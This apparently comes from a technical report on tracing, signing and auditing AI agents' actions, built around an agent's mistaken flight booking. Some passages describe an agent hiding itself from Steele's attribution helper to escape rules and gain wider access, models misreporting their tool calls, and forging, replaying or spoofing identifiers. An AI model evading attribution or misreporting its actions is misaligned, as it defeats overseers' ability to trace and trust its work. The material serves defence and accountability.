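| del-001 | int-002 | AI provider | The user's agent gives the agency's agent permission to book flights until 10:30 |
| act-001 | int-002 | agency | The agency's agent searches a fare database and sorts the results by departure time |
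| int-003 | act-001 | agency | The agency's agent asks the airline's agent for "one business-class seat, non-cancellable" |
| del-002 | int-003 | agency | The agency's agent passes the permission to book on to the airline's agent |
| act-002 | int-003 | airline | The booking system issues the ticket as booking-88310 |

The investigator starts with booking-88310, which is on the ticket. The airline looks it up and finds act-002:

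```
{
  "event_id": "act-002",
  "trace_id": "trace-f19",
  "parent_id": "int-003",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": "airline-agent-2",
  "on_behalf_of": "user-123",
  "operation": "book_flight",
  "transaction_id": "booking-88310",
  "delegation_chain": ["user-123", "cheapfare-3",
                       "agency-agent-7", "airline-agent-2"]
}
```

The transaction_id is an addition to the draft's sample action record. Without that field, the airline would need another way to find the record from the ticket.

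The investigator can use trace-f19 to ask the agency and the AI provider for their records too. The parent of act-002 is int-003, in which the agency's agent asks for a business-class seat, so the airline's agent booked what it was asked for. The parent of int-003 is the fare search, act-001, which sorted flights by departure time and did not take price into account. The parent of act-001 is int-002, which contains the word "cheapest". The user's agent therefore passed on the user's condition correctly, and the agency's agent dropped it before or during the search.

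The delegation and authorisation records wouldn't have revealed this error, because the permission covered all flights and the booking took place before 10:30. Comparing the wording of int-002 with the search that followed reveals it. A program can follow the parent identifiers, but it can't detect the error by looking for the word "cheap" in the search, because a correct search would have expressed it as a sort by price, so a person or another model has to compare what the two mean.

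The investigator also can't tell from the records why the agency's agent ignored the price. A compaction could have dropped the condition, or the agency could have told its agent to prefer early departures. To find out, the investigator needs the prompt that the model received just before the search. The draft would let an interaction record include the model's reasoning when it is available, but the agency might consider both the prompt and the reasoning confidential.

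### If the agency has no records

Now suppose the agency kept no records, so act-001, int-003 and del-002 don't exist. The airline's record still has trace-f19, so the investigator can tell that it belongs to the user's request. But the record's parent is int-003, which nobody can produce.

The AI provider's records contain a request for the cheapest seat, and the airline's contain a business-class booking. The airline can say that its action record shows the request as it arrived. The agency can reply that it asked for economy and the airline's record is wrong, or claim that the message from the user's agent arrived without the word "cheapest". The investigator may find the agency's story unlikely but must still decide whose records to believe, and each company has a financial interest in that decision.

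An investigator can no longer determine from the records what the agency's agent received or what it sent. Even an investigator who trusts both remaining companies, and so concludes that the agency was at fault, can't tell whether its agent chose the wrong fare in the search or made an error in the message to the airline. The agency may need to know which mistake it made to prevent another wrong booking.

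If the airline's records are missing instead, the case is still fairly clear, because the agency's own int-003 shows its agent asking for a business-class seat, and a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself. If the AI provider's records are missing, the agency can say it never received the user's condition. Which records matter most depends on where the error happened, and nobody knows that when deciding what to keep.

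A simple improvement would be to have both the sender and the recipient record each message. The AI provider and the agency would then each have a copy of int-002, and the airline would have a copy of int-003 even if the agency lost its own. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an option that could have a similar effect, in which each agent keeps its own store of records and sends them to the other agent's store over the connection they already use. They note that this places more trust in the companies than an independent store would. It also doesn't help if the agency's agent never sends its records.

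### From a code change to the agent's log

The code-hosting site GitHub has a coding agent, Copilot, that works in the background on tasks programmers give it and saves its changes as commits. Each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as a co-author. In March 2026, GitHub announced in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* that commit messages now also include a line called Agent-Logs-Url, with the address of the log for the session in which the agent made the change.

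A programmer who finds a strange line of code months later can look up the commit that introduced it and open the log to see how the line came about. According to GitHub's documentation, the logs show Copilot's internal reasoning and the tools it used to understand the code, change it and check the result. GitHub also signs Copilot's commits and displays them as "Verified".

This takes a single link, without a tree of spans or a delegation chain. It works because GitHub runs the agent, stores the log and hosts the code. The airline could add a similar link to the ticket only if the agency gave the airline an address for the agency's log and let the investigator read that log.

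Even on GitHub, people can break the link between a commit and the agent's log. If a programmer merges several of the agent's commits into one and writes a new message, the link may disappear. If somebody copies the agent's code into another project by hand, the new commit names that person as the author and has no link. If the log no longer exists but the link remains, readers can still tell that an agent made the change, but they can't follow the link to find out why.

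### From a payment to the user's consent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, links a payment to the user's instruction through signed documents called mandates. Following a trace back to the instruction means going through every company in between, but a mandate accompanies the purchase, so the seller can check it before taking the money.

The first version of the protocol has three kinds of mandate. If the user is present, the seller signs the contents of the shopping cart and the user approves them by signing a *cart mandate*. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the user signs an *intent mandate* that sets conditions for the purchase. The bank and the card network receive a *payment mandate*, which records that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

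With a cart mandate, the user in the flight example would have seen "business class, non-cancellable" and a price before paying. Many users would have declined to sign. A user who signed anyway would have a weak claim to a refund, since the seller could produce the signature.

An intent mandate would help less with a word like "cheap". In the first version, the shopping agent writes a description of what the user wants and the user confirms it. The mandate can also require a refundable purchase, and setting that option would have ruled out this ticket. But if the agent's description said only "a flight to Lisbon on 12 November" and the user confirmed it without noticing the omission, the signed mandate would support the wrong version of the instruction. The user's original message would then be the best evidence of the mistake, if the AI provider had kept it.

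## Stopping identifiers from being forged, copied or replayed

An investigator who traces the business-class ticket back to the user assumes that every identifier along the way is genuine. If a stranger's agent had booked the seat under the identifier agency-run-5521, the trace would lead to the wrong run and possibly the wrong customer. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately use someone else's ID, for example to send spam. The innocent user might lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system was at fault.

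### Three ways to falsify an identifier

Chan and colleagues distinguish three attacks and suggest an existing technology against each. In *tampering*, someone changes an ID on its way from its author, usually the AI provider, to the service. In *ID spoofing*, an attacker makes up an ID and claims that the provider issued it. In *instance spoofing*, an attacker takes a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent.

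| Attack | Example | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | A machine between the agency and the airline changes run 5521 to 5522 | TLS, the encryption behind https addresses | TLS protects one connection at a time, so a proxy that decrypts the request can still change it |
| ID spoofing | A fraudster invents a run of the agency's agent | The author's digital signature on the ID | Anyone who steals the signing key can produce valid IDs |
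| Instance spoofing | A fraudster copies a real ID from a log and books a seat under it | A signature that ties the ID to one particular output | The fraudster can resend the whole signed message |

The provider creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a single character of the signed text, the check fails.

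To prevent instance spoofing, the provider has to sign the ID together with the output it belongs to, such as the booking request. If the provider signs only the ID, the fraudster can copy the signature along with it. Chan and colleagues cite C2PA as an example, a standard that ties signed statements about origin to images and other content.

Even then, the service relies on the provider's software to attach the right identifier to each request. If a provider signs for all its agents with one key, and a bug attaches one run's identifier to another run's request, the signature will still be valid.

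Chan and colleagues call IDs verifiable if they withstand all three attacks, but stress that such IDs can still be inaccurate. They note that OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the safety document that an ID might link to. A user can also lend an ID to someone else, or buy something through an identified agent and pass it on, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. Signature checks can't detect this because the signatures are real. The paper therefore advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive or as their only evidence.

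### Why a random identifier proves nothing

Software often creates session identifiers by drawing random bits. Two sessions could get the same identifier by chance, which would mix two users' histories in an investigator's search. For *n* identifiers of *b* bits each, the probability of at least one such collision is approximately

p ≈ 1 − exp(−n² / 2^(b+1))

The formula comes from counting pairs. There are about n²/2 pairs of identifiers, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^b, so the expected number of matches is n²/2^(b+1). The probability of no match is then roughly exp(−n²/2^(b+1)).

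If 100,000 sessions are given random 32-bit identifiers, the probability that at least two share one is about 69%, even though there are about 4.3 billion possible identifiers. This is because the expected number of matching pairs is 10^10/2^33, or about 1.16. With 128 bits, the probability of a collision is only about 10^-15, even for 10^12 sessions. Four-character codes like 7f41, the session identifier in an earlier example, have only 16 bits, so a collision becomes more likely than not after about 300 sessions.

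Long random identifiers are unique in practice and nearly impossible to guess, provided that the random generator works properly. But a fraudster can still copy one. If a travel agency's agent sends its session identifier to an airline, a hotel and a car-hire firm, anyone who can read their logs can put the same identifier in another request. The identifier can't serve as a secret password because it is meant to be shared with other companies.

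### Replaying a signed payment

Suppose that the agency's agent also pays €60 for the user's hire car. The agency's software signs this request to a payment service:

```
POST /payments
Host: pay.example

{
  "session_id":      "agency-run-5521",
  "transaction_id":  "pay-4410",
  "pay_to":          "Lisbon Cars",
  "amount":          "60.00 EUR"
}

signature over everything above:  kT82m...
```

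A dishonest employee of the car-hire firm finds a copy of the agency's signed payment request in a badly protected log. The employee can't raise the amount without invalidating the signature, but can send the same request again. The signature is still valid, so the payment service pays another €60. Both payments have the agency's genuine session identifier, so an investigator might conclude that the agent paid twice by mistake.

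The agency can prevent this by adding a nonce and an expiry time, and signing them together with the rest:

```
created:  10:00:00
expires:  10:01:00
nonce:    m4Xw92Lc
```

The table shows how the payment service would respond to the original and to two copies.

| Arrival | Signature only | With an expiry time | With an expiry time and a nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:01, original | pays | pays | pays and stores the nonce |
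| 10:00:20, copy | pays again | pays again | rejects the copy, because it has seen the nonce |
| 10:07:00, copy | pays again | rejects the copy as expired | rejects the copy as expired |

The expiry time also reduces the storage needed to check nonces, because the payment service can delete each one after a minute instead of keeping it forever.

If two copies of a request reach two of the payment service's machines at the same instant, both machines may look up the nonce, find it new and pay. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that a service has to check and record a nonce in one indivisible step that covers all its machines. They add that if the store of nonces is unavailable, the service shouldn't take a valid signature as evidence that nobody has replayed the request.

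The employee's copy might also arrive before the original. The payment service would then pay once, as the agency intended, and reject the original. If the agency's software tried again with a new nonce, the idempotency key would prevent a second payment.

### Access tokens tied to a key

An ordinary OAuth access token works for anyone who has it, so a thief who copies one from a log can use it until it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines how to tie a token to a private key, so that the token is useless without that key.

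It works like this for a booking:

1. The software of the agency's agent creates a key pair. It asks an authorisation server for a token and includes its public key in a short signed message, called a DPoP proof.
2. The server issues a token tied to that public key.
3. The software signs a new proof for each request to the airline and sends it with the token.
4. The airline checks that the key in the proof matches the token and that the proof was made for this request.

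These are the main fields of the proof:

| Field | Content | What the server can detect with it |
|---|---|---|
| jti | a unique value, for example 96 random bits | a repeated proof, if the server remembers earlier ones |
| htm and htu | the method and web address of the request | a proof made for another address |
| iat | the time of creation | an old proof |
| ath | a fingerprint of the access token | a proof made for another token |
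| nonce | a recent value that the server supplied | a proof made in advance |

Only some servers supply the nonce, which protects against an attacker who briefly runs malicious code inside the client. Without it, that code could sign proofs with future dates and send them to the attacker with the token for later use. The nonce stops the attacker from preparing proofs in advance, because the server's next value is unpredictable.

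The standard does not try to stop malicious code that stays in the client and uses the key there. It also does not help against a hijacked agent, because the agent's software still signs valid proofs for the attacker's bookings.

A proof includes the request's method and address but not its body, where the airline would find the words "business, non-cancellable". Fett and colleagues rely on TLS to protect the body.

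A valid DPoP proof shows only that the caller has the key that the token is tied to. It doesn't establish which agent is calling either, because the client chooses its own key. An agent platform could create a new key for every run, which would make the proof more informative and prevent a token stolen from one run from working in another.

DPoP (Fett and colleagues) became a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's formal standards, in September 2023. The IETF's page for it still listed that status at the end of August 2026.

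### Signed web requests

DPoP requires a token issued by an authorisation server. An agent visiting a website for the first time has no token and no earlier relationship with the site. Web Bot Auth, described in a draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, is meant for this case. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing selected parts of a web request.

The agency's agent might send the following, with the signature and key shortened:

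```
GET /flights/lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agency.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1791368400;expires=1791368460;
                 keyid="ba3e...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:x9Tq...:
```

The airline reads the address in Signature-Agent, fetches the agency's public keys from a fixed location there and checks the signature. It can keep the keys for later requests. The address it fetched the keys from identifies the agent, so the agency can replace its keys and still be recognised.

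A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the listed parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. They leave delegation to other specifications. A missing signature isn't informative either, since most web requests have none.

The signature in the example covers only the airline's domain name ("@authority"), the agent's address and the signature's own details, which the draft allows. Anyone who copies the request could therefore attach its signature to a booking with any content at the same airline until the signature expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours and doesn't require a nonce. If the agency had signed its hire-car payment with only these minimum fields, the dishonest employee could have changed the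 amount and the payee as well.

An agent can close this gap by also signing the method, the path and a fingerprint of the body. Meunier and Major didn't make the fingerprint compulsory because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and because software would have to hold each request body in memory before sending it. That is reasonable for a search engine's crawler, but a service that accepts payments should require the extra fields. Services may also skip checking nonces. According to *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog, Cloudflare's verifier doesn't check them, and the company instead recommends a signature lifetime of about one minute. A thief could still replay a request within that minute.

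The draft also describes a mistake that would let an attacker impersonate the agency. Suppose the airline stores all the public keys it has seen and looks them up only by key identifier. The attacker publishes a key at their own address, and the airline stores it. The attacker then signs a request with that key but writes the agency's address in Signature-Agent. The airline finds the key in its store, accepts the signature and attributes the request to the agency. The agency can't detect or stop this, because the airline never fetches the agency's keys. The draft therefore requires services to look up each key together with the address that published it.

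A stolen key can still work after the agency removes it from its published list, because a service may accept the key until its saved copy of the list expires. The draft's sample list allows services to keep a copy for a day, and the draft provides no faster way to cancel a key.

Web Bot Auth can carry a signed session identifier but doesn't supply one. The agency's address is the same for all its runs and therefore doesn't distinguish them. The draft lets an agent sign additional headers, so the agency could add one containing agency-run-5521. Nobody could then alter the identifier without invalidating the signature, though the airline would still depend on the agency to attach the right one.

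An IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to IETF records, so it is not yet a standard. Some companies already use the method. Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, reports that Cloudflare is working with Mastercard and American Express on a Web Bot Auth layer for purchases by agents. Signing was still rare among agents at the end of 2025.

### Visa's registry of approved agents

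Web Bot Auth lets a shop recognise an agent it has met before, but doesn't help it decide whether to trust a new one. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) adds a list of agents Visa has approved. The agent signs its request under the same HTTP standard. The shop reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks the signature against it using the agent's public key, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains.

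According to VentureBeat, the agent sends three kinds of information: whether it is there to browse or buy, whether its user already has an account with the shop, and, optionally, payment details. The shop, or a company that handles its web traffic, checks the signature against Visa's registry.

Visa ties each signature to the shop's domain and to one type of operation, browsing or payment. A thief who copied a browsing request therefore couldn't use its signature to pay. The minimum version of Web Bot Auth lacks this protection. Visa also says each signature is valid only once, but a shop has to store past signatures to enforce this.

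The signed data include what Visa calls a "unique session identifier". Visa describes it as protection against replay, which suggests that it works like a nonce, a value used only once. If it stayed the same for a whole run, a shop couldn't use it alone to tell a copied request from the agent's next one. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that two requests from one run share the same identifier.

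Visa presents the signature as evidence that the agent has the user's permission. In the flight example, the airline would learn that an approved agent wanted to pay and perhaps which customer it was acting for, but not what that customer had asked for.

Visa developed the protocol with Cloudflare, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, and published sample code in October 2025. Digital Transactions names the payment processor Nuvei as a supporter. In November 2026, Visa's website offered the protocol to merchants and independent developers. This support lets merchants check signatures, but it is weak evidence that many do.

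### A coding agent's session in a cloud log

Visa and Web Bot Auth identify agents that visit other companies' websites. Many coding agents instead work on an engineer's laptop with the engineer's own credentials, so a cloud service's log attributes everything they do to the engineer. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, December 2026) demonstrates how to put the agent's session identifier into CloudTrail, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) log of requests to its systems.

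Steele divides the task into three problems. One is to find out whether an agent caused a request. This is fairly easy with cooperative agents, because they set environment variables, named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Claude Code sets CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID, Codex sets CODEX_THREAD_ID, and Amp sets AMP_THREAD_ID. Steele's helper program, which fetches AWS credentials, looks for these variables.

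It is harder to prove to a remote server that the helper's answer is true, because an agent on the same laptop could replace the helper with a program that gives false answers. Steele uses App Attest, which Apple added to macOS 27, to let a server verify cryptographically that a message came from an unmodified copy of a particular application. The helper also keeps a private key in the Secure Enclave, a protected area of the Mac's chip, where other applications can't use it.

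The remaining problem is to get the answer into the log. After checking the helper's message, Steele's server issues a signed token that names the engineer, the agent and the session. A new AWS feature called trusted identity propagation copies those details into CloudTrail. This is a shortened version of the resulting entry:

```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-01T11:22:45Z",
  "eventName": "GetCallerIdentity",
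  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "onBehalfOf": { "subject": "aidan" },
    "transactionContext": {
      "IdentityProvider": {
        "agent": "amp",
        "agent_session": "T-01a23088-452b-732d-aa36-8e4103be2f0d",
        "agent_evidence": "env"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The entry shows that Amp made the request for the user aidan, in a session that aidan can look up in Amp. The value "env" means the helper identified the agent from its environment variables. If someone found a storage folder missing, they could trace the deletion in CloudTrail to the conversation that led to it. An administrator could also write a rule that lets engineers open certain files but refuses the same request from their agents.

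Steele calls agent detection "best-effort". A malicious agent could start the helper without the variables that reveal an agent and disguise which program had started it. The helper would then report that it had found no agent, and App Attest would confirm that the report came from the real helper. The hidden agent would therefore escape any rule against agents and get the engineer's wider access. A program could presumably also copy another session's identifier into the variable, which would be instance spoofing.

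Steele regards laptops as only partly trusted and intends the method to improve operations, not to lock systems down. An AI wrote all the demonstration's code, which Steele says he hasn't reviewed closely. The demonstration shows that the parts fit together, but a company would need a more robust version before relying on it.

### A watermark in the agent's choices

An intermediary can delete an identifier from a log as easily as it can copy one. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system, AgentAnchor, that hides a mark in the pattern of an agent's actions. Someone with a secret key can work out from a log which company's agent produced it. The mark identifies the agent's owner, not the session, but AgentAnchor uses the session identifier to make the mark harder to forge.

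At each step, the agent's software lists the possible next actions, such as the links and buttons on a page, and uses the model to give each one a probability. It then computes a key for that step:

step key = HMAC(secret key; session identifier, recent observations)

HMAC is a standard function whose output looks random to anyone without the secret key. The full formula also includes two fixed public labels. The "recent observations" are the last three things the agent saw, each sorted into one of four rough categories so small changes in wording usually don't matter.

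The software uses the step key to split the possible actions into two groups whose total probabilities are as equal as possible. It uses the key and the three most likely actions to select some of the eight bits in the owner's identifier. If the selected bits contain an odd number of ones, the software favours one group, and otherwise it favours the other. It raises the probabilities of the favoured actions, lowers the rest and draws an action at random using the new probabilities.

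A verifier with the secret key can recompute the groups from the log and calculate how well the agent's choices fit each of the 256 possible owners. To rule out chance, the verifier repeats the calculation with 1,999 random keys and accepts the result only if at most one of them fits as well as the real key. The log must also contain enough varied steps to single out one owner. Otherwise the verifier gives no answer.

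Rahaman and colleagues tested this with a small open model, gemma-2-9b-it, on 50 household tasks in a text game and 30 purchases in a simulated shop. From a single log, the verifier identified the correct owner for 42 of the 50 tasks and 13 of the 30 purchases. When it combined five logs from the same owner, it identified the correct owner for all ten groups of tasks and all six groups of purchases. It never attributed an unmarked log to anyone in these tests.

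They also simulated an attacker who studies 200 marked logs from the text game, learns which actions the mark makes more likely, and rewrites 50 unmarked logs to match. The table shows how many forgeries succeeded. "Passed as the owner's" means the verifier tested for a given owner, while "attributed to the owner" means it had to pick out the owner from all 256.

| What the step key depends on | Passed as the owner's | Attributed to the owner |
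|---|---|---|
| Recent observations only | 41 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Recent observations and a new session identifier | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Recent observations and a session identifier that the attacker has seen before | 44 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

Each new session identifier protects the mark by changing which actions the software favours, so an attacker's knowledge of old sessions is useless. The identifier doesn't have to be secret, but it must be new every time. AgentAnchor can't guarantee that it is new, so Rahaman and colleagues suggest that the verifier or the marketplace issue the identifiers and keep a list of them.

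For each step, the owner has to log the goal, what the agent saw, every action it could have taken, the probability of each action, the action it chose and the session identifier. The log takes about 1.2 kilobytes per step. The probabilities are the most demanding item because the owner needs direct access to the model to calculate them, and the verifier has to trust the logged values.

The watermark can also substantially change what the agent does. For example, it might make a travel agency's agent less likely to sort fares by price. Rahaman and colleagues limit the change at each step to 0.4 nats, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Within that limit, two equally likely groups could shift from 50:50 to about 91:9, and a group with a probability of 5% could rise to about 33%. The researchers don't claim that a marked agent does its tasks as well as an unmarked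 one.

The mark survives some editing. Renumbering the steps made almost no difference, and the verifier still identified all ten groups of five games after a program paraphrased the agent's observations. But when the researchers removed or replaced the session identifier, the verifier recognised none of the logs from the text game. An intermediary who wants to hide a log's origin therefore needs to change only one field, which undermines much of the reason for using a watermark instead of a signature. Anyone checking for the mark also needs the owner's secret key and could use it to forge marks, so an agency couldn't safely give the key to an airline it was in dispute with.

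The mark also doesn't show that any particular action in a log is genuine. Even after the researchers replaced 30% of the actions, the verifier attributed all ten groups of games to the correct owner. If the airline changed "economy" to "business" in its copy of the log, the verifier could still correctly name the agency as the agent's owner, and the agency would appear to have ordered the wrong seat.

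## Records that an outside auditor can check

When the agency's log shows a request for economy and the airline's log shows one for business class, an auditor has to decide how far to trust each log.

A company keeps logs for its own use, usually to find faults, and can edit or delete them. An audit record shows who acted, for whom, with what authority, on what and when, in a form that someone outside the company can check.

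Audit records can also be easier to search than plain logs. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted a failure in a simulated agent's records and looked for the related safety check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 lines, only one of them relevant. When the records had a separate field for safety checks, the search returned only the relevant one. The researchers chose both the failure and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in a real investigation.

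### Four properties of a record

An auditor would like the agency's records to have four properties:

- They are *unaltered*, meaning that nobody has changed an entry since the agency's software wrote it.
- They are *complete*, meaning that no action is missing.
- They are *true*, meaning that the agent did what the entries state.
- They are *sufficient to explain* why the agent did it.

A log can have some of these properties without the others. If the agency never recorded the business-class ticket, its log could be unaltered and still useless to the user. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) observes that companies often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. These logs reveal later changes, so they protect only the first property.

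### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain is the usual way to reveal changes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the entry before it.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to calculate by hand. The example below uses a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the amount in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain needs a fixed starting value, which is 0 here. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS".

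| Entry in the agency's log | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train ticket for another customer, €180 | 7 × 0 + 180 = 180 | 180 |
| 2. Flight to Lisbon, €940 | 7 × 180 + 940 = 2,200 | 200 |
| 3. Hire car, €60 | 7 × 200 + 60 = 1,460 | 460 |

If an employee of the agency later changes the flight's price in the log to €120, the price of an economy seat, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 180 + 120 = 1,380. The fingerprint should then be 380, but the log still has 200. If the employee also replaces 200 with 380, the mismatch moves to the hire car, whose logged fingerprint is 460 but should now be 720.

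(The toy function is far too weak for real use. A flight for €1,940 would have the same fingerprint as one for €940. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint in practice.)

The employee can avoid all this by deleting the flight and recalculating everything after it:

| Entry in the rebuilt log | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train ticket for another customer, €180 | 7 × 0 + 180 = 180 | 180 |
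| 2. Hire car, €60 | 7 × 180 + 60 = 1,320 | 320 |

Every fingerprint in the rebuilt file is correct, so an auditor who has only that file can't tell that a third entry ever existed. The file would pass a replay of the chain, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying it confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log. For stronger protection, they suggest registering fingerprints with an outside service.

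That outside service, called a witness, only needs to store the log's entry count and latest fingerprint from time to time. A witness that recorded them before the deletion would have a count of 3 and a fingerprint of 460. The rebuilt log has a count of 2 and a fingerprint of 320, so the auditor knows that someone changed it.

The open-source package halo-record, written by Brian Kuan, works this way. It adds one line to a file for each tool call, model call, data access or approval, and anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. The *halo-record* project page advertises "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", which is accurate only if somebody else runs the witness. A vendor who controls both the file and the witness can rebuild the file and update the two numbers. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that Kuan intends to fund the project by selling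 a hosted witness service. He describes the current users as mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

### Entries that nobody wrote

If the agency's software never recorded the flight, a witness can't expose the omission. The log would have had two entries from the start, and the witness would have stored 2 and 320.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a short proof of this. It compares two histories that are identical except that in one the agent broke a rule and its software left out the entry, while in the other the agent never broke the rule. The submitted log, its signatures and the witness's numbers are the same in both, so the auditor cannot determine which history happened by testing them. The paper also reports an experiment from another preprint, in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain that the agent's software kept about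 itself flagged none, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

The proof implies that, in a dispute, a customer could use one authentic record of the purchase and a full list of the permissions given to the agency's agent to show that it exceeded its authority. The agency can't use its own log to show that its agent never did so. It needs independent records that would have revealed any unauthorized purchase.

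Entries also go missing by accident. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a ledger that records each decision to let an agent act and what happened next. When the test cases ran one after another, the ledger captured every step. When several programs wrote to it at once, it silently lost records:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
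| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns and forcing each record onto the disk before the next. The ledger then lost no records in five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that reads the ledger also skipped damaged lines without a warning, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them. These results come from one researcher's system on one computer, and other ledgers may lose fewer records or none. Where records are missing, an auditor could easily mistake the gap for concealment.

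### Transparency logs and attestation

The witness in the example stores two numbers for one company. A transparency log does a similar job for many companies and also protects against a company that shows different people different histories.

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, an auditing service separate from the agent signs each record and registers it with the transparency log, which returns a receipt. From then on, the agency can't deny that the record existed with that content. Every auditor with access to the log sees the same history. The agency can register just a fingerprint of the conversation and keep the conversation itself elsewhere.

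Without fingerprints published elsewhere, the agency could keep two versions of its log, one with the flight for the airline's auditor and one without it for the tax office. Each version would be internally valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this with ten pairs of logs that shared a beginning and then diverged. Checking a single log detected none of them, while comparing logs with fingerprints published elsewhere detected all ten.

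Their system, the Agent Flight Recorder, uses a Merkle tree to keep such comparisons small. The software pairs the fingerprints of 100 events and hashes each pair, then pairs and hashes the results until one fingerprint, the root, is left. To prove that the flight is among the 100 events, the agency gives the auditor the flight's record and seven other fingerprints, one for each level of the tree. The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the published one. The software can also encrypt each event with a separate key, so an auditor who investigates three events needs only three keys and can't read other customers' bookings.

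The Agent Flight Recorder publishes its roots on a blockchain, a register that many computers maintain together. Each root also depends on the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. With a blockchain, two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whose register to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have agreed on one. For a company's internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough.

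Attestation is evidence about which software produced a record and how that software was configured. The evidence can be as weak as a statement signed by the software itself or as strong as a measurement made by the computer's hardware and examined by a separate verifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish attestation, which addresses the question "is this record authentic?", from transparency, which addresses "did this record exist as claimed?"

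The agency's entry states that its agent asked for economy. A transparency log could establish that the agency registered this entry at 10:02 and hasn't changed it since, and attestation could establish that an unmodified copy of the agency's recording software wrote it. But that software might have recorded what the agent reported, and the agent might have been wrong. Steele's laptop demonstration has the same weakness, because a genuine helper program can pass on a deceptive agent's answer.

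Attestation could also make omissions harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest sending every tool call through one attested program, so that a third party could check that nobody had switched off the recording. They haven't built this, and an agent might still find a route around the program. Their current system explicitly doesn't aim for completeness.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering records with several transparency logs and comparing them where the risk justifies it, so that auditors don't depend on a single verifier or log. They accept that this fails if all the operators collude.

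### The airline's own record

A language model can misstate what it did, so the agency's agent may report that it booked economy when it booked business class. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software running the agent sign a receipt for every tool call and compare the receipts with the model's account. If the account lists five flights from a search and the receipt lists three, the software detects the mismatch. It can also find calls that the model invented or left out. The agency can use these checks to catch its model's errors, but they don't protect the user from the agency, which controls the software and can change it.

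The agency can't edit the airline's action record, which shows the request as it arrived. The record is therefore stronger evidence of what the agent ordered than the agent's own report, but it isn't evidence of what the user wanted.

The airline's records can also expose gaps in the agency's, provided that both companies log the same transaction identifiers. Suppose that the airline has three bookings from the agency that morning:

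| Transaction identifier | In the airline's log | In the agency's log |
|---|---|---|
| booking-88309 | yes | yes |
| booking-88310 | yes | no |
| booking-88311 | yes | yes |

Shared identifiers let the auditor see that the Lisbon flight is missing from the agency's log without trusting the agency or understanding its software. Without them, the auditor would have to match bookings by time and price, which is unreliable for a busy agency.

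The airline has its own interest in the dispute and could alter its log later. *Notarized Agents* (2026) addresses this with a system called Sello, in which the service signs a receipt for each action and files it in a log that other parties witness. The receipt is encrypted for the agent's owner. Anyone with the access token the agent used can calculate the token's fingerprint and look up all the receipts filed under it, so the token also serves as an identifier.

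The paper acknowledges that the log's operator could fail to return some receipts. An agent that contacts no participating service produces no receipts, so its owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. A service could also collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt. The paper proposes guarding against this by looking for related receipts from other services. For example, a genuine flight booking should have a matching payment.

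The same idea is the best fallback if the airline keeps no records, a case for which Kühlewind and Birkholz have no remedy. The payment service would still have a record of the €940 payment. If economy seats cost €120 that day, the auditor can reasonably infer that somebody bought a business-class ticket. But the payment record doesn't settle the companies' dispute over whether the agency asked for business class or the airline's agent chose it.

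### Why the agent acted

The table compares the mechanisms for the agency's records of the flight.

| Mechanism | Unaltered | Complete | True | Explains why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain kept by the agency | only if nobody rebuilds it | no | no | no |
| Hash chain with an outside witness | yes, up to the witness's last visit | no | no | no |
| Transparency log | yes, from registration | no | no | no |
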